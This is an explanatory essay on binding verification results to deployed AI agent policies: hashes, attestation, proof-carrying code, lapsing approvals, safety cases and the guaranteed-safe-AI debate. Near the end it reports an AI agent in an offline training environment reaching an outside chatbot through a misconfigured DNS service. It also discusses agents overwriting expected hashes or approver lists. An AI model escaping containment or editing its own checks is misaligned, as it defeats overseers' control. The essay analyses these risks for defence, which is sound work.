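A passing result for the refund gate applies only to the files that the checker read, so someone has to confirm that these are the files in use. Someone with the authority to approve their use also has to do so, because no property of the files can determine whether that use is permitted.

### Hashes, signatures, builds and attestation

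A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same result. If the installed gate has the same hash as the checked one, the two files are identical for all practical purposes. The comparison doesn't show who wrote the file or how good it is.

A digital signature links the file to a person or organisation. The signer computes it from the file's hash and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes. That person may have stolen the key, and the signature remains valid even after the organisation withdraws that version of the file.

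Programmers usually review source code but run a compiled file, which has a different hash. In a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools and settings gets an identical file, so outsiders can confirm which source a compiled file came from. This check doesn't catch compiler bugs, because everyone would get the same faulty file.

Remote attestation provides evidence of what a distant computer is running. A protected chip records the hashes of programs as they load and signs them with a key that never leaves the chip. The company checking the computer sends a random number with its request, and the chip includes it in the signed reply, so nobody can reuse an old reply. If the recorded hashes match the expected ones, they show which programs the computer loaded. An attacker may still have taken over one of those programs after it loaded, and the company has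 to trust the chip's maker.

### A verification record for the refund gate

A hash is useful only if someone has recorded what to compare it with. A verification record lists everything that a pass depends on. This one is for the refund gate, with invented and shortened hashes:

| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Policy | gate.py, SHA-256 7c1e…a4 |
| Model | gate.model, SHA-256 b209…5f |
| Properties | refund.props, SHA-256 e83d…17, containing P1, P2 and P4 |
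| Checker | Program name, version 2.3, SHA-256 410b…c8 |
| Options | Compare full states, no step limit |
| Bounds | One customer; search finished after three states |
| Verdict | P1, P2 and P4 hold |
| Certificate | The invariant "c = r, and never v = 0 and r = 1" |
| Conformance | Report comparing gate.py with gate.model, SHA-256 95fa…02 |
| Assumptions | Every refund request goes through the gate; the database tests and sets r in one operation; nothing resets v or r; the payment system pays once for each approved refund |
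| Signer | Verification team |
| Expiry | 1 June 2027, or earlier if a listed file, tool or assumption changes |

The property file needs its own hash because the verdict "all properties hold" looks the same after someone deletes a property such as P4, which rules out a gate that refuses everything. Readers need the bounds entry to know that the check didn't cover mix-ups between customers. The conformance entry is needed because the hashes of the gate and the model identify the two files but don't show that they agree.

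The company also has to keep the files themselves, because a hash can confirm a copy but can't recreate a lost original. *Mechanizing Typed Regulatory Actions for Security Tokens* (Kim, 2026) describes a project that had to document the replacement of 14 files one by one after an old version of a proof library disappeared from its public address.

### Harmless edits and changed tools

If a programmer adds a comment to gate.py, its hash changes although the gate makes the same decisions. *Beyond Policy Engines* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar false alarm. Four of the paper's archived result files no longer matched their recorded hashes because the line endings had changed. The numbers were intact, but the reviewer still marked the archive as blocked.

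For the refund gate, the easiest remedy is to rerun the check, since it covers only three states. When a check takes days, engineers can remove irrelevant differences before computing the hash. Kim's project does this for line endings. But a rule about which differences to ignore can be wrong. In Python, for example, the spaces at the start of a line determine whether it belongs to the "if" above it. A rule that ignored spaces could treat a gate without its guard as identical to the checked one.

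The opposite failure is more dangerous. Suppose the payment provider updates its refund tool to retry payments that seem to have timed out. Some of those payments did go through, so some customers get their money twice. The gate still approves only one refund per customer, and the hash of gate.py is unchanged. Gopinath (2026) similarly argues in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* that an AI model's harmless advice becomes consequential once the model can make the payment itself.

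A verification record should also cover connected tools. For a tool that the company runs, the record can list the hash of the program and its settings. For an outside service, it can list only a version number and the date of the last test. These identify the service less reliably because the operator may change it without changing the version number.

An agent may also acquire tools that no record lists, for instance by opening an account with a second payment provider. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) proposes quarantining such accounts until a policy has checked what the provider actually created.

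### What identifies a language-model policy

When a language model chooses the actions, the record has to list everything that must stay fixed for the policy to give the same answers: the weights, numerical precision, prompt (including any tool descriptions), parser, seed and sampling settings, hardware and serving software. The serving software matters partly because it may shorten long prompts.

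A company that rents a model over the internet usually knows only the model's name. The provider can change most of the items on this list without changing the name, and the customer can't compute a hash of weights it never receives. The provider could offer remote attestation. If it doesn't, the customer can use a saved table of the policy's answers.

The refund gate's record doesn't need to identify the model, because P1 and P2 hold whichever model sends the requests. The company can replace the model without repeating the check.

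### Proofs about deployed Ethereum bytecode

Identifying the running program is unusually easy on Ethereum, a public blockchain that runs programs called contracts. A contract's compiled code, its bytecode, is public and usually can't change after deployment. Baek (2026), in *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics*, proves properties of this bytecode rather than of its source code.

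In July 2023, an attack exploited a difference between the source code of several Curve trading pools and the compiled code. The source specified one lock shared by all the functions that move funds, but faulty versions of the compiler gave each function its own lock. This let an attacker start a withdrawal, call the deposit function before the withdrawal had finished, and profit from the half-updated accounts. The pools lost tens of millions of dollars. Someone who verified the source and assumed the compiler was correct would have concluded that the lock worked.

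Baek's proofs cover eight contracts from 2017 to 2026. One of them, WETH9, holds about 2.16 million ether, Ethereum's currency, and has 3,124 bytes of code. Baek proved that an ordinary holder can withdraw ether from it under stated conditions, and derived a formula for the exact cost in gas, the unit for Ethereum's fees. The formula was exactly right for all 3,748 real withdrawals that Baek checked. The proof assistant Lean checks the proofs against a formal description of Ethereum's virtual machine. That description passes all 34,205 official test cases for the relevant versions of the rules.

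Three links between the theorems and the live contracts still need other evidence:

- **The bytes.** Three separate providers returned identical code for each contract in October 2026. Baek counts this as evidence rather than proof, which would have to start from the blockchain's own records.
- **The stored data.** The WETH9 theorem assumes that the contract's stored balances meet certain conditions at the start. Nobody has yet checked this for the live contract, because it requires a complete list of its storage. For a contract that handles withdrawal requests from Ethereum's validators, the data did meet the conditions at the start.
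- **The rules.** The theorems cover the four versions of Ethereum's rules in force since May 2025. Once the next upgrade, Amsterdam, takes effect, they will no longer apply to histories that continue past it, even though the contracts' bytecode and hashes will stay the same.

### What hash binding leaves open

Kim studies a contract for security tokens, which are digital versions of assets such as shares. An authority can use the contract to freeze, seize or confiscate them. Kim leads the project and helped write the proposed standard behind it, but the study is unusually explicit about what each kind of evidence can't establish:

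| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| File hashes and a repeatable build | Which source and settings produced the compiled code | Whether the compiler is correct |
| Proofs in Isabelle, a proof assistant | Properties of a mathematical model | Whether the compiled code behaves like the model |
| Tests that caught all 121 planted faults | The tests can detect those faults | Other kinds of fault |
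| A record of one deployment (none exists yet) | Which contract runs at one address | Whether it is safe to operate and its orders are lawful |

All twelve groups of evidence in the project pass, but they don't combine into a proof of the whole system. One theorem is called `end_to_end_refinement`, although it assumes the link between the model and the running code without proving it. A reader can use a hash to confirm that they have the genuine theorem, but they still have to check its assumptions.

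A deployment record would have to specify the blockchain, the address, the compiled code, the starting values, the role assignments and the connected contracts. The role assignments matter because the same code would execute a thief's commands if the thief's account held the authority role.

Kim also proves that the contract can't distinguish a case in which a sale took place and the recipient is the rightful owner from one in which neither is true, because it can receive identical inputs in both. It may seize a token exactly as specified even if the order to seize it was unlawful.

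### From a pass to permission

A pass is evidence that the gate has certain properties, but someone with the authority to permit its use must still approve it for a stated use. For example, the head of payments might approve the refund gate for refunds of up to $100 in one country. The verification team that signed the record can't give that approval, and it doesn't cover store credit.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) explicitly separates assessment from authorisation. An assessment counts as evidence, and a policy determines how much it contributes to the decision to authorise an action. Just before the action takes effect, the system should confirm that the assessment concerns the same operation and is still current, but the paper's prototype doesn't yet do this.

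*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a certificate that ties a specific version of an agent to its test results and to a stated use. The stated use specifies the permitted actions, the subject area, the applicable regulations and one of four levels of autonomy, from making suggestions to acting alone. For example, an agent that looks for money laundering may report a suspicious payment but not approve a loan. The test results come from simulated scenarios, which are weaker evidence than a pass from a model checker. In a pilot study, the scenarios covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements.

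### Proof-carrying code

George Necula and Peter Lee developed proof-carrying code in the 1990s so that a computer could safely run programs from strangers. They first tried it on small programs that filter network traffic inside an operating system. It works as follows:

1. The host, the computer that will run the program, publishes the properties it requires.
2. The program's author sends the program together with a proof that it has those properties.
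3. The host works out from the program it received what the proof must establish.
4. A small checker tests the proof, and the host runs the program only if the proof is valid.

Suppose a payment company requires every gate that connects to it to satisfy P2, "no second refund". A software supplier sends a gate with the invariant c = r as the proof. The payment company builds the table of permitted steps from the gate it received and confirms that every step preserves the invariant. If someone removed the guard on r in transit, a second refund breaks the invariant and the company rejects the gate. If someone only added a comment, the proof still works. The method therefore tolerates harmless edits, and it doesn't matter who wrote the gate.

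A change in a connected tool can go undetected unless the proof covers that tool. The host chooses the required properties and keeps the authority to refuse a gate, even one with a perfect proof.

In proof-carrying authorization, the person making a request attaches a proof that the stated policies and credentials allow it. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier system that gathered the necessary policies from several websites and built such a proof. But the proof doesn't show that the collection includes every policy that could forbid the request. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) adds that it may also not show whether the permission still holds if the request or the state later changes.

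### Binding-complete admission

Wang and colleagues, who work for a security company, give the example of an action that two policies, A and B, must both allow. A allows it, but B forbids it. If the software that collects the policies passes on only A, the policy engine correctly returns "allow", even though the action shouldn't go ahead.

Signing the policies doesn't prevent this, because a valid signature on A is not evidence about B. The engine can also skip a policy during evaluation. Cedar, Amazon's policy language, skips any rule that causes an error and reports the error separately. If a rule against large refunds fails because the request lacks an amount, another rule may still allow the refund, so the surrounding program has to detect the error.

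Wang and colleagues therefore propose a separate gate that accepts an "allow" only if it can tie the decision to all of the following:

- every required policy, according to a trusted list that doesn't depend on which policies the software happened to load;
- the correct issuer, version and hash of each policy, and evidence that it is still valid;
- the exact action, including its target;
- the approvals that the action needs under the rules in force before it;
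- the engine's answer to this request, and not to an earlier or different one.

A proven mismatch leads to rejection, and missing evidence leaves the case unresolved. The action does not go ahead in either case. An expired policy stays on the list of requirements, so its absence blocks the action. The gate can't detect that a policy is missing if it was never on the list.

The team tested the gate with Cedar and with Open Policy Agent, another widely used engine. It ran 72 scenarios with each, for a total of 144 cases. The results matched expectations in 135 cases, and the other nine involved unsupported features or properties the team doesn't claim. In 24 of the 144 cases, the gate stopped the request before the engine ran.

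The gate's review history is more informative than its final score. A review of the first version found 15 requests that the gate wrongly admitted, and the second version also failed its review. After the final version had passed, another review found that the gate admitted an otherwise valid payment request with a required field deleted. The team's separate program for checking the gate admitted it too, because both treat a missing field like an empty one. This fault has not been fixed. The project carried out these reviews itself, partly with AI tools.

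The gate also depends on the engine to apply the policies correctly. When the team forced a wrong "allow" for a payment above the limit, the gate admitted it, because by design it doesn't check amounts again. The experiment stopped before execution, so it doesn't show that a real payment system couldn't be bypassed.

### Approvals that expire when the facts change

A valid approval can become invalid before the system acts on it. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. It approves a claim for $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200, above the agent's limit.

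Rechecking the amount would stop this payment, but not every change crosses a numerical limit. In another example, a senior underwriter reviews three departures from the guidelines and approves an insurance policy. An inspector then reports a fourth. An ordinary access check still passes because the approval is on file and the agent has access to the right tool, even though the underwriter never considered the fourth departure.

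Bhadane and colleagues therefore separate the approval from an allowance, which is the system's current permission to act on it. The system stores every fact, rule and version used in the decision. When one of them changes, the allowance lapses and the system decides again. Changing the value back doesn't restore the allowance, because the change stays in the log. The system must also prevent any relevant change between the final check and the action, or the refund gate's problem with two simultaneous requests would return.

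In a scripted replay of 42 cases, the system found 15 approvals that later changes had invalidated. It stopped 14 of the approved actions and compensated for the other, which had already taken effect. The replay shows that the mechanism works as designed, but not that it outperforms other systems, because the comparison version never rechecked approvals.

An agent that can return to an earlier point in its work may also repeat requests it has already made. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that buys a laptop for a school. The agent saves its state, gets approval and authorises payment to one supplier. It then restores the saved state to look at another supplier. That state has no record of the approval or the payment, so the agent might request both again.

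The refund gate has the same weakness if the agent can restore r to an earlier value. Going back to a point before the refund would reset r to 0, and the gate would permit a second payment. The pass for P2 therefore depends on storing r where the agent can't change it. In the system that Zheng and colleagues propose, a protected log keeps past authorisations. A verdict on whether the agent may restore an earlier state applies only to the log as it stood during the check. If the agent does anything relevant after the check, the system discards the verdict and checks again.

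### When approval lapses in regulated fields

Regulators have long had to decide which changes to a product require a new approval. In aviation, the main standard for software is DO-178C. An authority such as the US Federal Aviation Administration approves software only as part of an aircraft or equipment. After a change, the developers work out which parts of the software it affects and verify those parts again. They must also do this analysis for a new compiler or processor, even if the source code is the same.

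A supplement, DO-333, lets developers use proofs and model checking in place of some reviews and tests, but they must justify their assumptions and the soundness of the method. DO-330 covers the tools. If developers rely on a tool to replace or automate a required step and don't check its output, they must qualify it, which means showing that it is reliable enough for that use. If a small program checked every certificate from a model checker, developers could argue that only that program needs qualification.

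In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, the law has allowed a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes, how the maker will test and introduce them, and their risks. If the Food and Drug Administration authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. This exemption doesn't cover changes that fall outside the plan or fail its tests.

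The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk AI system after a "substantial modification". This means a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified and documented in advance don't count. Some systems also need a certificate from an outside body, which must be renewed at least every four or five years, depending on the type of system.

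Under all of these regimes, the outcome depends on what a change affects, not just on whether the hash changed. The two that allow planned changes require the plan to exist before the change. These rules were not written for refund gates, and Tuan and Sanyal point out that there is no comparable standard yet for the AI agents companies use. But a company could use the same approach by having its head of payments approve in advance any refund limit up to $200, provided that each new version passes the checker on the same properties. A limit of $250, or a gate that also handles store credit, would need a new decision.

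### Changes that an AI proposes

When an AI agent edits a policy, someone has to decide who may approve the result. A company might automatically approve edits that pass two checks. The first is a containment check, which confirms that the new rules allow no request the old ones refused, so the edit can only make the policy stricter. A stricter policy could still block valid refunds, so the new version must also pass P4.

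If the new rules allow more than the old ones, the solver can produce an example, such as a $150 refund without a manager's approval. The example should go to someone who could have granted that permission directly. For a stricter rule, Greenlight's preview of blocked calls can inform the decision in the same way. A second AI model's review can also serve as evidence, but it cannot authorise the change.

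A change to the approval rules must satisfy the old rules. Wang and colleagues give the example of two members, A and B, who must both approve any change. If A proposes to remove B, A's vote alone would be enough under the new rules, but those rules don't apply until both members have approved them. For the same reason, an AI that may edit the refund limit shouldn't be able to edit the list of people who approve its edits.

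The agent also shouldn't have write access to the property file, the checker's settings, the recorded hashes or the signing key. Otherwise, an agent that has to fix a failed hash comparison could replace the expected hash with the new one. Kim's project tests for this replacement and rejects it.

The approver also has to decide what happens to transactions already in progress. For example, a $90 refund may be approved but still unpaid when the limit drops to $50. Gopinath argues that a new version must preserve the meaning of pending actions and earlier commitments, and that a revised rule can't erase an earlier violation.

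Human approval is only as good as the approver's understanding of the change. In Baek's work on Ethereum contracts, AI agents wrote the proofs in fifteen days, while Baek decided what the theorems should mean, how to word the published claims and which version of the formal machine to use. Baek read the theorems and asked the agents to explain them, but didn't trace every definition in full. Two errors of meaning, of a kind Lean can't catch, were found during the work. In one, a theorem about a trading contract could match another contract's answers to the wrong calls.

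## How much a passed check adds to a safety case

Before approving the refund gate, the head of payments has to weigh the checker's pass together with everything else the company knows about the gate. In many industries, companies set out such evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organized, defensible argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the 1988 fire on Piper Alpha, which killed 167 people. *Safety Cases* (2024) reports that six British industries use them.

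AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, says a developer needs three things to show that a system is safe: a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking the two. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds a scope, the conditions under which the argument holds. A passed check is evidence, and it supports a safety claim only if several other claims are also true.

### The top claim and its doubts

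Suppose the company makes this top claim: "The gate will not cause serious losses when it handles refunds in one country until June 2027." The scope limits the gate to orders for which the payment system sets the amount, because the model doesn't include amounts. In this invented example, the argument needs four sub-claims, each with a doubt, which is the probability that it is false.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What could be wrong | Doubt |
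|---|---|---|---|
| The gate satisfies its properties in the model | Verdict and certificate | A bug in the checker | 0.001 |
| The properties cover every way the gate could cause serious losses | List of hazards, planted faults | Nobody thought of some hazard | 0.1 |
| The model matches the running system | Conformance tests, bank records | Two simultaneous requests both get through | 0.1 |
| The installed gate is the one that passed | Hashes | Someone replaces the file later | 0.01 |

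The argument is sound only if all four sub-claims are true. The probability that at least one is false can't be higher than the sum of the doubts:

0.001 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.211

So the argument is sound with probability at least 0.789, no matter how the doubts are related. If they are independent, the probability is 0.999 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.801. It could be as high as 0.9 if the same mistakes cause several sub-claims to fail together.

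A perfect checker would add about 0.001 to these figures. Halving the doubt about the properties would add 0.05 to the lower bound, so the company would gain far more from another week looking for hazards than from a second proof of the same properties.

How much the check was worth depends on what the company knew before, so it could be more than 0.001. If the engineers had given the gate a 70% chance of satisfying its properties, the argument would have been sound with probability 0.56 before the check, assuming independence, and the pass would add 0.24. If a careful review had already raised the 70% to 98%, the pass would add only about 0.015. A pass is worth more for a policy as long and complicated as Tether's than for the refund gate, which has four states, few enough that a reader can do most of the checker's work by eye.

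The gate may be safe even if the argument fails, so the 0.211 is not the probability of a loss. For example, the model may have left out a harmless delay. If the gate is safe in 70% of the cases where the argument fails, it is safe with probability 0.789 + 0.7 × 0.211, or about 0.94.

The weakest part of the calculation is its inputs. The company might estimate the doubt about the checker from known bugs, but a 0.1 doubt about hazards nobody has thought of is a judgment, and another engineer could reasonably say 0.3. The calculation is more useful for deciding where to look next than for reporting that a gate is "79% safe".

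### Combining a proof with tests

Tests can reduce some of these doubts because they involve the real system. Suppose the gate has either no fault or one that causes an error in 1 of every 1,000 requests, and the probability of a fault is 0.2. The company then runs 3,000 realistic requests and finds no errors. A faulty gate would get through this test with probability 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.05. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a fault falls to

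(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05) ≈ 0.012

If the fault causes an error only once in a million requests, the same test leaves the doubt at almost exactly 0.2. A proof covers rare runs as well as common ones, so it helps most with faults that tests are likely to miss. Such faults matter if an attacker can trigger them on purpose.

In 2007, Bev Littlewood and David Wright modeled a safety argument with two "legs", one based on testing and the other on formal verification, and calculated how much confidence each added. In one plausible example, the second leg cut the doubt to a third. But they also found cases in which adding a second leg reduced confidence in the claim, even though its evidence was entirely favorable.

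For example, suppose the company claims only that the gate makes an error in at most 1 of every 1,000 requests, and expects about 1 in 2,000. In 3,000 tests, it should find one or two errors, and the probability of finding none is about 22%. If the testers find none, they may have been lucky, or they may be working from a wrong description of the refund rules and so can't recognize an error. If the company gave the second explanation a probability of 10% before the tests, and testers in that position would never report an error, the clean result raises it to about 33%. If the engineers took the checker's properties from the same description, the clean result also makes the proof less convincing.

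Littlewood and Wright left open how often this happens in real projects. In practice, different people should write the tests and the properties, preferably working from different sources. For the refund gate, the testers could use customer complaints and bank records.

### A component that may be perfect

Many systems have two safeguards. Suppose the company adds a fraud monitor that examines every refund request, and the system pays only if both the gate and the monitor approve. The monitor misses 1 in 100 improper requests. If the gate also missed 1 in 100, as many as 1 in 100 could still get through, because both may miss the same difficult requests. Multiplying the two rates to get 1 in 10,000 would be correct only if the misses were independent.

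In 2012, Littlewood and John Rushby showed that multiplication is justified if one of the figures is instead the probability that a component is imperfect. Let p_A be the probability that the monitor fails on a randomly chosen improper request, and p_B the probability that the gate has any fault at all that could let such a request through. Then

P(both fail on that request) ≤ p_A × p_B

The gate can fail only if it is imperfect. Whether it is imperfect is settled before any request arrives, so it can't depend on which request comes next. If p_A is 0.01 and p_B is at most 0.211, the upper limit from the safety case, we can expect at most about 0.2% of improper requests to get through.

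This argument suits formal verification well. A proof doesn't readily give a failure rate such as 1 in 10,000, but it can be good evidence that a small component has no faults of a certain kind. The claim that a large language model never fails is much less plausible, so the simple gate is the better candidate for the component that may be perfect.

The formula depends on several conditions:

- One working component is enough. If the gate could pay without the monitor's agreement, the formula wouldn't apply.
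- The test requests resemble the real ones. An attacker who has learned how to fool the monitor can raise p_A to nearly 1, and the limit then rises to about 21%.
- The uncertainty about one figure is unrelated to the uncertainty about the other. Suppose each figure is equally likely to be zero or twice the value above, and they are always zero together or doubled together. The limit then doubles to about 0.4%.

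A mistake that affects both components is a more serious problem. Littlewood and Rushby suggest giving it a separate probability C and assuming the worst, namely that both components then always fail. The limit becomes

C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

If there is a 5% chance that the company misunderstood its own refund rules when it built both the gate and the monitor, the limit is about 5.2%. Nearly all of the limit comes from that 5%, so a better monitor would hardly help.

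### VIPER and the word "proved"

A safety case can also overstate what a proof covers. In the 1980s, the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British military laboratory, designed a simple microprocessor called VIPER for safety-critical systems. The laboratory described the chip at several levels, from a specification of what each instruction should do, through a diagram of its main blocks, down to individual logic gates. The plan was to prove that each level matched the one above it.

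Avra Cohn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, used a proof assistant to verify the upper levels, but the proof for the block diagram remained incomplete. For the lower levels, the laboratory relied partly on simulation. In a review for NASA, Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt concluded that nobody had formally verified the whole design. Publicity for the chip had nevertheless presented it as proven correct. Charter Technologies, which had bought rights to sell VIPER products, sued the Ministry of Defence in 1991, alleging that these claims had misled it. Charter went out of business before trial, so no court ruled on what "proved" means.

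The dispute mattered whether or not VIPER chips worked. A customer who reads "proved correct" may assume that every link from the specification to the chip has a proof, and may then skip tests they would have run if they had known about the simulation. Cohn pointed out that even a complete proof would only relate one model to another, and that neither a physical chip nor its designers' intentions can be the subject of a proof. Smith and Fetzer had made similar arguments about programs.

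A safety case should therefore replace "the design is proved" with a separate sub-claim for each link. For VIPER, this would have shown a proof for one link, an unfinished proof for another and simulation for the rest.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs to play a much larger part in AI safety. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that mathematical proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. They propose having powerful AI systems find the proofs and simple, trusted programs check them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, describes a broader approach with three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. These correspond to the environment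 model, the properties and the checker in model checking, but on a scale that could extend to biology or human society. The result may be an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of an absolute guarantee.

Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. One of his examples was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the landing software, but this didn't establish that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On these figures, removing every software fault would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

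Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a popular tool for testing Python programs, makes a related objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that a proof about a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches the world. He would prefer researchers to spend their time directly studying what could go wrong and why. He still wants formal verification to be one of the safety methods in use, and objects mainly to exaggerated claims about it.

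The two sides disagree partly because they are discussing proofs of different claims. Both critics attack the idea of a DNA synthesis machine that provably makes nothing harmful to people. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Defenders reply that the proposals include much narrower guarantees, such as a machine that can't make certain known pathogens, a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or AI hardware that stops working after a fixed time.

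The narrower claims are far more realistic. A program can compare every requested sequence with a list, and a proof can establish that the machine never makes a sequence on that list. These measures don't protect against a new pathogen or a customer who orders harmless-looking fragments and joins them later. The proof would support one sub-claim of the machine's safety case, and the rest would need other evidence.

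Dickson uses biology to illustrate how far researchers are from building the world model. In 2022, researchers simulated a minimal cell with two billion atoms for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, all larger than that one. Even a perfect simulator would need data about the starting state of whatever it simulates, and a map of one millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

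Omohundro replied that the laws of physics behind everyday events are already known, and that each branch of engineering has tested models and design rules based on them. This is a good reply for bridges and computer chips, but knowing the basic laws doesn't give a verifier a model it can use. Engineers usually rely on measured data and on approximations made for a particular purpose. Nobody predicts how water freezes under pressure by starting from the equations for elementary particles. Known laws also don't provide a list of everything an AI system might affect. A programmer can prove that a program never writes outside its own memory, but would find it much harder to prove that its ordinary messages never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's server, because the proof would need a model of that server that includes the bug.

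If the doubt about the refund gate's model were 0.9 instead of 0.1, the four doubts would add up to more than 1, and the lower limit on the argument's soundness would be zero, however good the proof was. A doubt that high seems reasonable today for a claim about human biology.

**Whether AI will close the gap.** Omohundro also cited experts who correctly predicted that language models would prove theorems as well as human PhDs by 2026. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) mentions that OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, as an example of how large research set-ups have become. Finding proofs is therefore much less of an obstacle than it was when the two sides first argued.

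Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but doubted that it would soon help much with models and specifications. That doubt now looks too pessimistic for software, since agents with access to the source code get perfect conformance scores on SysMoBench. But those agents could compare their models with a program they could run as often as they liked, which isn't possible for the effects of a new virus on people.

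Omohundro accepts that nobody can verify arbitrary software, but says engineers can design systems so that their safety is provable, which avoids the impossibility theorems about checking every program. Chip designers already do this to some extent. In 2023, one team split up the problem of verifying a circuit for double-precision division and completed the proof in 7.5 hours of computing. Once engineers have proved a result about one part, they can assume it when proving a larger system. For whole chips, however, they still rely heavily on simulation.

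Hatfield-Dodds replies that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. The policy networks that Gross verified were tiny by comparison. Replacing language models with ordinary verified software would avoid the problem, but Hatfield-Dodds expects such software to perform worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He also argues that restricting AI to tools that only give answers wouldn't remove the danger, because a user can write a simple loop that repeatedly asks the tool for the best next action and carries it out.

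A permission gate avoids part of this objection, because checking it doesn't involve the language model's weights. This is close to the main aim Omohundro later described, which is to protect computers, networks and hardware from AI attacks and to let a trusted checker accept or reject an untrusted AI's designs. But the refund gate only limits refunds, so the agent could still insult customers.

The critics are therefore right that proofs can't yet support a claim such as "this AI will not harm people". Their arguments are much weaker against a narrow claim about a gate that engineers designed for verification, if they can test whether the model matches the real system.

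### What developers' safety cases contain

AI companies have begun to adopt safety cases, but these mostly use evidence other than model checking. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any large reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because AI models can behave in new and complex ways as their abilities grow.

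According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documentation has to cover training the model to behave as intended, containing it in a restricted environment, and monitoring it. The evidence includes reviews of the training data, repeated attempts to break out of the environment, and logs that nobody can alter. If a new problem might invalidate the safety case, the company has to be ready to pause every run that relies on it.

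A member of another team must also look for flaws in the argument and write a dissent report, and each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run. A dissent report addresses a known weakness of safety cases. After a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an official inquiry found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. They had missed the hazard that probably caused the fire.

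OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, applies a similar approach to the whole path from training to public release. As 日本時事新聞 reports, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before its release. The reviews consider the model and its safeguards. The evidence for OpenAI's several layers of protection comes from tests, simulated attacks, monitoring and investigations of past incidents, not from model checking.

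One of these incidents shows what a formal check could add. On September 20, an AI agent in a training environment that was supposed to be offline sent questions to an outside chatbot through a badly configured DNS service, the system that translates internet names into addresses. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but stopping the task took another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks in two independent layers.

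Network rules are a permission policy, so engineers can use a solver to check containment, as with the refund agent, by asking whether the rules allow any message from the training environment to reach an outside computer. Given an accurate model of the DNS settings, the solver could have found the path before an agent did. A model that included the firewalls but not the DNS service would have passed the check. Such a model might also have left out the service that supplies software packages, through which other OpenAI agents had reached the internet in July.

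OpenAI's stop mechanism is another good candidate for model checking. A central system called Control Room can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and output also stops if Control Room becomes unavailable. The delay arises because the computers running the models store their permission to continue for a short time before checking it again. A small formal model with a clock could represent the order, the stored permission and a failure of Control Room. A checker could search every sequence of these events for one in which output continues more than 35 seconds after the order, including cases that are awkward to test, such as a server that restarts just after the order. Engineers would still have to measure the delay on the real machines.
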